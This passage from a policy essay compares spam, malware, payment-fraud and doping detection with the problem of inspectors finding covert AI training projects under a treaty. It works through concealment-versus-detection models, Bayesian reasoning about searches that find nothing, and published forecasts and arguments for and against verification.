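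Spammers began to misspell words, put their text in pictures and pad messages with innocent passages. But large email providers could see the same message arriving at millions of addresses, check the sender's history and learn from every user who marked a message as spam. Google says Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. At that rate, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day could still get through.

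*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in which two American universities and the security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. By April 2025, AI was generating at least 51% of the spam, but only about 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. Attackers used AI mainly to polish their writing and to produce many versions of the same message.

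The researchers could check how often their AI-text detectors were wrong by running them on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in 2022, which people had almost certainly written. But the study includes only emails Barracuda had already detected, so it can't show whether AI helps spam get through. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, is not worried as long as AI-written spam remains text. Better prose doesn't hide a suspicious link or a sender's bad history.

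### Malware and software flaws

Antivirus programs originally compared files with fragments of known malicious code. Virus writers responded by scrambling each copy so that no two looked alike, and detectors began to judge programs by their behavior. Criminals could also use a service called Scan4You to check their malware against dozens of antivirus products before using it, without alerting the products' makers. According to US prosecutors, one customer used the service to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from an American retailer's customers.

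Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives often find that leading antivirus products block 98% or more of current threats, but they can test only malware that somebody has already found, which may be easier to detect than new malware. *TESSERACT* (2019), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, tested published malware detectors on about 129,000 Android apps. The detectors did much worse when they learned only from older apps than in tests that mixed old and new ones.

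Public evidence on AI-written malware consists mainly of individual cases. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a program that used a language model to write its commands while it ran. Much AI-written attack code is useless to attackers. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company VulnCheck review attack code published online. Fake AI-written code is now common for well-known flaws, and many other entries contain no attack code. This is almost no burden to attackers, but defenders have to sort through it.

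Much better data exist on software flaws, the weaknesses that let attackers in. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws. Because that share has held steady while the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too.

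Other counts also show exploitation rising, though more slowly than discovery. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them.

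Google's analysts conclude in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is changing how fast software flaws are discovered and exploited. According to their figures, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate of exploitation rose by about two-thirds. All these figures come from security companies, which use different counting rules. If 1.4% of 100,000 flaws were exploited, the total would be 1,400, about ten times Google's count.

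Early in the surge, AI seemed to help people find flaws more than it helped them attack. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported this in July, citing a VulnCheck researcher. Although few of the flaws AI discovers have been exploited, about half of them let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

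Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is monitoring for attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck set up in seven countries, running software that stores medical records. Attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. None of the software's flaws appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so anyone relying on that list would have counted them as unexploited.

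### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It tried to give defenders an advantage by sharing the model with selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

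The defenders found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed, though the list may omit some repairs. On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

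Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Greig reports that Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly weaponising known flaws, rather than to many new secret ones. A defender who is slow to install the fix may end up worse off than before its release.

Treaty inspectors could get a similar head start if AI companies let them test seals, sensors and detectors with new models before release. But they would also need the money and authority to replace faulty equipment at every site. If replacing a sensor design takes 18 months, inspectors with a two-month lead would mostly find flaws they couldn't fix before the model's release. A state with its own leading AI laboratory may also have an equally capable model before the inspectors do. Early access would be most useful against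 states and smugglers that depend on public models.

### Payment fraud

Banks compare each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and with known patterns of fraud, and block or question the ones that look suspicious. European rules also require strong customer authentication (two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone) for many electronic payments. According to the European Central Bank's reports on card fraud, losses fell by about a third while these rules were taking effect, from 0.041% of the value of card payments in 2016 to 0.028% in 2021.

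EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's summary of its joint report with the European Central Bank, puts fraud across all the main kinds of electronic payment at about 0.002% of their value in 2024, or €1 in every €50,000. According to The Paypers, total losses were €3.4 billion in 2022, €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024, while the rate stayed about the same. However, rounding the rate to 0.002% could easily hide an increase of a fifth.

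The authentication rules seem to reduce the fraud they were designed to stop. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the rules do not apply. Such payments would probably be riskier anyway, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

Fraudsters adapted by persuading customers to send them money. The customer makes the payment and so passes every identity check. Payment Expert (2025) reports that this kind of manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, after a sharp rise from 2023. Fraud losses that year were €2.5 billion for bank transfers and €1.3 billion for cards.

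Deepfakes make such deception easier. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues. But manipulation includes every kind of trick, from a simple phone call to a deepfake, so its share of losses does not show how much AI contributed. The official figures also lag behind the technology. nocash.ro's *The future of fraud fighting* (2026), an account of a report by the payments company EBA Clearing, was still using the 2024 figures in June 2026.

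A treaty could produce the same shift. Once inspectors can reliably detect forged records, a cheater may find it easier to use genuine signatures, identities and meter readings than to fake them. The cheater could pressure an honest data-centre manager into approving a false job, or have a legitimate factory vouch for the electricity that hidden chips use.

### Doping tests and the number of athletes who dope

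Doping laboratories test urine and blood for banned substances, or what the body turns them into. If a screening test finds something suspicious, the laboratory runs a more specific test to confirm it. Only 0.97% of 278,047 samples failed in 2019, according to a World Anti-Doping Agency release (WADA, 2020), and 0.80% of 288,865 failed in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* reports that the rate had earlier stayed around 2% for years, despite more tests and more sensitive methods.

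Those low percentages do not measure how many athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. Each athlete thought of somebody's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question it answered, so a "yes" did not reveal that an athlete had doped.

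They could still estimate how many athletes admitted doping. Of 1,000 athletes, about 333 would get the birthday question, and about half of those, 167, would answer yes. If 457 athletes answered yes in all, the other 290 must have come from the 667 who got the doping question, so about 44% of them admitted doping. The actual estimates were 43.6% at the World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. The University of Tübingen reports that only 0.5% of the drug tests in Daegu and 3.6% of those in Qatar were positive.

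The survey figures are disputed. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) analyses a second survey from the same events, which gave athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. This produced much lower estimates, 21.2% and 10.6%. The paper adds that most other studies of this kind put doping between 0 and 25%, and that many athletes do not follow the instructions in such surveys, including an estimated 32% in the second survey at Daegu.

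Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, reply that the second method also put the use of food supplements at 8.6%, while other studies of elite athletes find about 70%. Athletes had to count the true statements in their heads and might have missed some. Allowing for such mistakes, Ulrich and colleagues estimated from the same answers that at least 37% of athletes at Daegu and 40% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. They still consider their original results, with lower limits of 30% and 45% respectively, the most plausible.

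The supplement result gives strong reason to distrust the lower figures, but it does not prove the higher ones. Petróczi helped to invent the counting method, and Ulrich led the study that used the birthday question, so neither side is neutral. Blood tests are a useful third source of evidence. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, compared blood values from Daegu with those expected in doped and undoped athletes.

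| Evidence from Daegu, 2011 | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | 0.5% positive | Substances still detectable at the event |
| Blood values (Faiss and colleagues) | 18%, range 14–22% | Blood doping among endurance athletes |
| Counting survey (Petróczi and colleagues) | 21%, range 10–33% | Knowing use of any banned substance or method in the past year |
| Birthday survey (Ulrich and colleagues) | 44%, range 39–48% | Knowing use of any banned substance or method in the past year |

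Even the lower survey figure is about 40 times the share of positive tests. Part of the gap exists because a test detects only recent use, while the surveys cover a year. The gap may also be smaller in other groups. In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024), 6.5% to 9.2% of American athletes admitted using something prohibited when asked directly. The most common admission was cannabis use in competition, at 4.2%. About 1% of the American athletes tested in 2021 received a sanction.

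### The athlete biological passport

Athletes have repeatedly changed what they take. Laboratories introduced a test for EPO, a hormone that boosts red blood cells, in 2000. Some athletes then turned to small, frequent doses or to transfusions of their own stored blood, which contains no foreign substance to detect. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) describes newer drugs that raise the body's own production of EPO or help red cells mature in other ways.

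The athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, is used to detect the effects of doping rather than the drugs themselves. It records an athlete's blood values over months and years. At first the permitted range depends mostly on other people's values, but it adapts to the athlete as more samples arrive. *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* describes how experts examine any value outside the range and consider innocent explanations such as illness.

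Small blood transfusions often escape the athlete biological passport. *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection* (Andersen, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which volunteers received about 130 millilitres of their own red cells, enough to improve their performance. The passport's limits caught 29% of them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. In another experiment with larger transfusions, the automatic limits caught 20% of cyclists, but an expert who reviewed their records over a season, without knowing who had received blood, caught 80%.

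Andersen and colleagues tested two new markers on 47 volunteers. Reviewers who saw each person's full series of results correctly identified 22 of the 23 who had received a transfusion and 23 of the 24 who had not. The series also included the weeks after the volunteers donated the blood, when the markers changed most. With an automatic limit, the better marker caught only 42% after the transfusion and wrongly flagged 8%.

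The passport has led to sanctions against more than 100 athletes, and it helps testers decide whom to test for EPO. Its effect on the amount of doping is less certain. Athletics adopted it in 2011, and Faiss and colleagues estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping that year and 15% in 2013, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also harder to trust because the Moscow laboratory whose database someone later altered analysed the 2013 samples.

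In doping control, AI has so far helped mainly with routine laboratory work. Park and Son (2026), in *Robust Chemometric Machine Learning Framework for Screening-Stage Triage in Antidoping Urine Analysis*, trained a program on 684 urine samples from athletes, 56 of them positive. On 137 samples they had set aside, it found 98% of the positives on average, and just over half of the samples it flagged were positive. They estimate that it cuts reviewing time by more than 99.8%. But those 137 samples included only about 11 positives, and all the positive examples came from cases that existing tests had confirmed. The study therefore shows that AI can speed up the search for known substances, but not whether it can find doping that laboratories now miss.

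*Integrating Advanced Metabolomics and Machine Learning for Anti-Doping in Human Athletes* describes less encouraging results from a model that used biological and performance data from elite female weightlifters to predict suspicious cases. It identified about 67% of the sanctioned athletes from the 2008 Olympics, 56% from 2012 and 25% from 2016. The decline could mean that doping became harder to recognise, though the number of athletes is small.

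### How a treaty compares

| Contest | Cases | Feedback for the detector | Cost of one miss | Who controls the evidence | Is the evader a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Billions of messages a day | Minutes or hours, from users | Usually tiny | The email provider | Rarely |
| Malware | Many thousands of new files a day | Hours to years | From a nuisance to a national emergency | The computer's owner, until an attacker takes control | Sometimes |
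| Payment fraud | Billions of payments a year | Days or weeks, from victims | Usually one customer's loss | Banks | Rarely |
| Doping | Nearly 300,000 samples a year | Weeks to years, often never | An unfair result | Testing agencies and laboratories, some under state influence | Sometimes |
| AI treaty | Perhaps a handful of serious violations | Months to years, perhaps never | Possibly a decisive military lead | Largely the inspected state | Usually |

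An email provider can miss one message in a thousand indefinitely and still offer a good service, because each miss does little harm and users report many of them. A treaty could fail after one miss, if a secret training project gave its owner a decisive lead. Suppose states attempt ten such projects while the treaty is in force, and inspectors have a 90% chance of stopping each one. On average they would stop nine, but there is a 65% chance that at least one project would succeed.

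Averages matter more when a single project requires the same risky act many times. If a cheater has to place 100 orders for chips, the risk adds up with each order, as it does with each scattered site. Treaties can create this situation by setting limits that only large, long projects can break.

Fraud control has a different advantage, because victims notice that their money is missing and complain to the bank. A secret training run has no such victims to report it. Malware defense is closer to treaty inspection, since some attackers work for governments and stay hidden for years. But the defender normally owns the computers and can inspect them at any time, which treaty inspectors cannot do in another country.

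Doping is probably the closest match to cheating on a treaty. Athletes may have expert help, they know roughly what laboratories can detect, and no victim comes forward with proof. Governments have sometimes helped to hide the evidence, as Russia's did at Sochi, and national agencies do much of the testing. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that 3.6% of India's 7,113 samples were positive in 2024, compared with 43 of China's 24,214, or 0.2%. Less doping, a different choice of athletes to test or weaker testing could each explain China's lower rate, and the figures alone don't show which.

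The inspected governments also help pay for the inspections. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the World Anti-Doping Agency approved a budget of $56.3 million in November 2026, while the United States had not paid $11.4 million in dues dating back to 2023. An AI inspectorate funded the same way could lose much of its income just when it accused a major contributor.

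A large training run is easier to detect than doping in some ways. A small dose may disappear from an athlete's blood within hours or days, whereas the training run uses chips and electricity for weeks or months, and inspectors have more kinds of evidence to combine. But sports authorities already know who the competitors are, while a treaty inspectorate may have to find undeclared sites. Doping control is therefore a better guide to checking known data centres than to searching for secret ones.

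### Lessons for inspectors

The clearest lesson from doping control is that a low number of detected violations is very weak evidence of how many there are. A treaty inspectorate that reported 99% of its checks as clean would need another way to measure what it missed. It could estimate this with staged violations, in which a cooperating state hides chips without telling the inspectors who have to find them.

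Anonymous surveys would be less useful for finding secret AI projects than they are in sport, because they can detect only practices that are fairly common. If inspectors put the birthday question to 1,000 AI workers, asking about undeclared projects instead of doping, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A project known to 50 of a country's 10,000 AI researchers would involve only 0.5% of them, far too few for the survey to detect.

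The passport's design transfers better. Comparing a data centre with its own history should catch smaller changes than comparing it with an average site, and Kimpson's test on a single chip suggests this can work. In the sports experiments, experts who reviewed a whole season of records caught four times as many cases as the automatic limits did, which supports using such reviews. AI could make them affordable at every site. But the passport shares the problem of contaminated references, because an athlete can dope before giving the first sample.

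High catch rates for spam and malware should carry little weight in treaty planning, because they depend on having many examples and correcting mistakes quickly, and treaty inspectors will have neither advantage. Software defenders can also remove a flaw permanently once they find it. Hinton says Cisco's researchers expect the current surge to level off as AI works through old code, which would eventually favour defenders. Inspectors could benefit similarly by blocking whole methods of cheating, for example with chips that sign their own readings, instead of training a detector to recognise each new disguise.

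## Models and forecasts of the balance

Older contests show how detectors have done so far, but a treaty would have to work for years while AI improved on both sides. Allison and Herzog make the most developed attempt to calculate how the balance might shift, modelling a race between states' ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme and the world's ability to find one. They offer the model as a way to structure the argument, not as a prediction, and its scores are index points that nobody can measure.

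### A race between hiding and finding

Concealment, P(t), starts at 20 points and follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years and g sets the speed of growth. Detection, D(t), starts at 50 and rises in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. The steps represent occasional upgrades, such as routine high-resolution satellite imagery. Detection starts well ahead because Allison and Herzog think it has the advantage today.

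In their slowest scenario, g is 0.23, so concealment would double every three years if it had no ceiling. Concealment catches up when P(t) equals 55, which happens when 1 + 5e^(−0.23t) equals 120/55, or 2.18. Then e^(−0.23t) is 0.236 and t is about 6.3 years. The upgrade in year 7 comes slightly too late, because concealment has reached 60 points by then.

The chance of discovering a secret programme depends on the gap, P − D:

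Chance of discovery = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.10 is the minimum chance of discovery, which allows for leaks and lucky finds however good concealment becomes. The chance of discovery is 89% when detection is 5 points ahead and 21% when concealment is 5 points ahead. The article also prints a simpler formula with the opposite sign, which would make discovery more likely as concealment improved. This is evidently a misprint, because the published results fit the version given here.

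Allison and Herzog then assume that some state starts a secret programme about once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. They multiply this rate by the chance that a programme escapes discovery, and add up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts. The table shows this number and the crossing dates that follow from their equations. With heavy investment, detectors gain 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and the 0.4 in the formula becomes 0.6.

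| Doubling time of concealment | Concealment takes the lead | Undetected attempts in ten years | Takes the lead, with heavy investment | Undetected attempts, with heavy investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | Year 10.3 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | Year 7.2 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | Year 1.4 | 0.39 |

An expected 0.40 undetected programmes in the decade means a 33% chance of at least one. In the fastest scenario, heavy investment delays the crossing by only about four months. Concealment has already reached 105 points by the second upgrade, in year 3.

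In another version, more states try to cheat when detection is weak, and the attempt rate can rise to four times its normal level. The fastest scenario produces an expected 1.44 undetected attempts, or a 76% chance of at least one. Heavy investment cuts the expected number to 0.90 and the chance to 59%. Investment helps more in this version because it holds the final gap to 38 points instead of 61, so fewer states try to cheat.

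### What produces the result

Under the formula, the share of programmes that escape detection rises steeply when concealment takes the lead, reaching nearly nine in ten once the lead is about ten points. Undetected attempts then accumulate at 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045 a year, so the total for a decade is roughly 0.045 times the years left after concealment takes the lead. In the slowest scenario that is 0.045 × 3.7, or 0.17. Even if concealment led from the first day, the total could not exceed 0.45. The fastest scenario's total of 0.40 is already close to that limit, so even faster AI could hardly raise it unless more states also tried to cheat.

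The attempt rate matters at least as much as the technology. Allison and Herzog support theirs partly by counting the clandestine nuclear efforts discovered between 1991 and 2024. Two of the four began before 1991, and the other two give a rate of 0.06 a year. This count leaves out any programmes that nobody found. If there were as many of those, the true rate and every figure for undetected attempts in the table would be about twice as high.

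The ceilings also favor concealment, which can reach 120 points, while even heavily funded detectors stop at 82. Concealment must therefore win eventually, whatever the rate of progress. The table's first row shows zero only because the count stops after ten years. Concealment takes the lead about four months later, and by year 15 the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.2.

Allison and Herzog assume that only concealment grows at the speed of AI. If detection followed the same kind of curve in the fastest scenario, rising from its starting point of 50 towards the same ceiling of 120, undetected attempts over the decade would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13. Detection and concealment would both end up near 120, and the chance of discovery would settle at 55%. Allison and Herzog test how sensitive their results are to six of their assumptions, but not to this one.

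The article's claim that raising the floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios also looks wrong. Under the article's own formula, the share of programmes that escape would drop from 90% to 85%, so the risk would fall by only about 6%.

### How far behind inspectors would be

Allison and Herzog treat the two sides differently because, they argue, the great advances in detection came in bursts, after crises. Governments gave nuclear inspectors wider powers after discovering Iraq's secret programme, and learned to combine trade, shipping and network data after A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network was exposed. Promising software can sit unused for years while states object on grounds of sovereignty, companies protect their secrets and agencies test whether it works. Meanwhile, a cheating state can use general-purpose AI that companies keep improving for other customers.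 Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, argue more broadly that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

This is good reason to expect a delay but little reason to give detectors a lower ceiling, because inspectors can eventually buy the same general-purpose models. The result then depends on the length of the delay. In the fastest scenario, if detection followed the same kind of curve but started two years late, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.30. Detectors would keep their lead throughout only if the delay were shorter than about 13 months.

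Cheaters may also be slow to adopt AI. Allison and Herzog cite the scholar Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to build new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that states probably already have people who can use it. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. Their reply seems right for writing code or forging documents, but it is less convincing for building and running a hidden data centre, which still takes electricians and spare parts.

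They propose making detection less dependent on crises. Governments, inspectorates and technology companies would offer prizes for new tools, search for new ways to hide a programme, and use what they found to upgrade detection quickly. A standing technical body could revise inspection methods without renegotiating the treaty. For an AI treaty, this power could matter more than the quality of the first detectors, which might be out of date within a year or two.

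### Measuring the race in chips

An AI treaty would allow a more concrete version of the model, because researchers can estimate both sides of the race: the smallest hidden site that inspectors would reliably find and the smallest site that could do serious harm. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a similar idea, the "enforcement breaking point", the level of computing at which an enforcement method stops working.

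Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and inspectors can find any site with more than 10,000, the rough limit for satellites when nobody has disguised the building. If the computing needed keeps falling threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the project would need only 10,000 in 2.1 years, and inspectors could then miss it. If better tools also halved the detection limit every two years, this would take 3.1 years. If, in addition to those better tools, restrictions on research slowed the fall in computing needed to a factor of 1.3 a year, the detection limit would fall faster than the project's needs, and inspectors could still find it.

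Today's threefold annual fall is a halving every seven and a half months, which is close to Allison and Herzog's fastest scenario. Inspectors cannot realistically improve their detectors that fast for long, so a treaty that depends on finding hidden sites also has to slow the improvement of algorithms.

*How to Catch a GPU* argues, however, that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards. Cheaters would still benefit from better algorithms, but they would struggle to replace chips that failed.

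### How forecasters reason without a track record

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. A forecaster who starts from spam filters would expect inspectors to catch almost all cheating, while one who starts from drug tests would expect them to miss most of it. Secret state weapons programmes are a closer match to a secret AI project, but there are few of them, and the known cases leave out those that stayed hidden.

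Another method is to split the question by evidence channel and estimate each part. Existing work provides some of the groundwork. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of each verification method, and lists human sources as highly feasible with less than a year of preparation. Scher ranks 28 methods by priority, informally weighing their costs and benefits. Neither estimates the probability of catching a cheater, so a forecaster would have to supply those numbers.

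Suppose a forecaster gives satellites a 10% chance of raising suspicion about a hidden site, and electricity data, trade records and informants 25% each. If these sources are independent, the chance that at least one raises suspicion is 62%. If inspectors then have a 70% chance of getting access and an 80% chance of arriving before the training run ends, the chance of catching the cheater in time falls to 35%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every source and still give very different answers, because one is estimating the chance of detecting a violation and the other the chance of stopping it.

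Assessing each stage of a project separately can also change how easy it seems to hide. Baker and colleagues list underwater data centres among the sites that inspectors would struggle to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines their use for training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents. A running site's heat would probably be detectable only in very shallow or calm water. Construction would be much easier to detect, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. The study concludes that hiding a data centre underwater is possible in principle but probably much harder than other ways of cheating.

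Extrapolating from test results is riskier, as the telemetry contest described earlier shows. In its first four rounds, the existing detector caught 6%, 20%, 48% and 71% of the training under the disguise that fooled it most. Extending that trend would have given about 90% in the fifth round, but the actual figure was 6%, because the researchers designed the fifth set of disguises with full knowledge of the detector. The trend measured progress against cheaters with limited knowledge, so it could not predict results against better-informed ones. Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion that defenders are favoured is also an extrapolation.

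### What a search that finds nothing proves

Inspectors will usually find nothing, and forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that should reassure them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret project, and a search would find such a project half the time. Of 100 comparable countries, 20 would have a project, and searches would miss 10 of those. Searches would also find nothing in the 80 countries without a project. That makes 90 clean results, 10 of them from countries with a project, so a clean result lowers the probability from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%.

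A second search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that no project exists than it seems if nobody knows how good the method is. In the table's last column, the forecaster thinks the method is equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of finding a project in each search, or poor, with a 10% chance, so the average is still 50%.

| Clean searches | Chance of a secret project if each search independently finds half | Chance if the method is either good or poor |
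|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |

If the first search misses a hidden project, the method is probably poor and will probably miss it again. More American visits to Israel's Dimona reactor in the 1960s, for example, would have added little confidence, because the visitors were not reaching the underground plant. Inspectors would learn more by changing methods, or by testing the first method on a site that a cooperating state had hidden.

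The result also depends on the starting figure of 20%. Someone who began at 60% would still be at 43% after one search found nothing, if such a search detects half of all projects. Rivals who distrust each other can therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it is safe to keep the agreement.

### Published estimates

No published estimate, expert survey or open forecasting question seems to give the probability of inspectors finding a covert AI project within a stated time. The nearest structured forecast concerns a different question. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The workshop used the IDEA protocol, in which participants make private estimates, discuss their reasons and revise their numbers, which the organisers then combine. On average, participants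 gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold.

The same method could produce estimates of detection, but the organisers would struggle to score them. If forecasters are asked whether a secret project exists and nobody ever finds one, the question will probably resolve as "no" even if the project succeeded. Forecasters would then earn good scores by underestimating successful cheating. Staged violations avoid this problem because the organisers know what they hid. For example, they could have a real team hide 1,000 chips and ask forecasters whether inspectors will find them within six months.

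The most specific figures come from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China agree to develop AI at a controlled pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the group expects the two governments to be able to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. A project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate covers how long a hidden project would take to become dangerous, but not how long it would stay hidden.

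The 98.5% figure is much higher than public records support. Epoch AI could name the owners of only about 78% of the chips, and knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. In the scenario, governments close most of the gap using chip companies' customer records. This is plausible for chips sold openly, but much less so for smuggled ones, whose records are false.

### Where optimists and sceptics part

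The optimists' best argument is that inspectors do not have to find everything. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. A covert project using smuggled chips would have far less computing than the permitted projects and could not keep pace with them. The initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Astral Codex Ten adds that the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. Under Plan A, the agreement also has to hold for only a decade or two, until researchers have learned to make more powerful AI safe.

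Part of this argument depends on the kind of treaty. Plan A lets monitored projects keep advancing, so a hidden project stays behind them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs, so a hidden project could take the lead. Tracing 98.5% of chips would also be far from enough to enforce that treaty. The untraced 1.5% of today's stock is about 300,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s and ran at 50% utilisation, they could together reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two hours.

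The sceptics doubt that a rival would let such a system work. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They expect that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese government would make sure that Chinese companies did not. As evidence that existing controls already leak, they cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

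Their point about models is a strong objection to a treaty that tries to limit what people do with AI. It is a much weaker objection to limits on large-scale training, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Dodge and Hochberg deny that any of the main inputs to AI can be inspected, yet they want strict export controls that cover even chips already sold. Enforcing those controls would require much of the tracking that inspectors would need. They also disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing their case against verification, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

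Their historical examples mostly concern what happens after detection. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Better AI would not have helped, because those governments lacked the will to respond. An optimist has to assume that the United States or China would act on good evidence against the other, and a detector's accuracy does not affect whether they would.

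On the technical question, the two sides disagree about how soon a small amount of hidden computing will be enough to train a dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once anyone can do so on a university laboratory's hardware, agreements between rivals who do not trust each other become impossible. Plan A's optimism depends on that point being decades away.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive this is to the pace of algorithmic progress. Algorithms would have to become 67 times as efficient for 1.5% of the world's current computing to do what all of it can do today. That would take 3.8 years if efficiency tripled each year, and at least ten if it grew by no more than about 52% a year. This test is cruder than the scenario's own, which also depends on how far the monitored projects have advanced by then. But it suggests that a covert project would need more than a decade only if the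 treaty greatly slowed research on algorithms or kept the results from the people running the hidden chips. Research on algorithms is also the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect.
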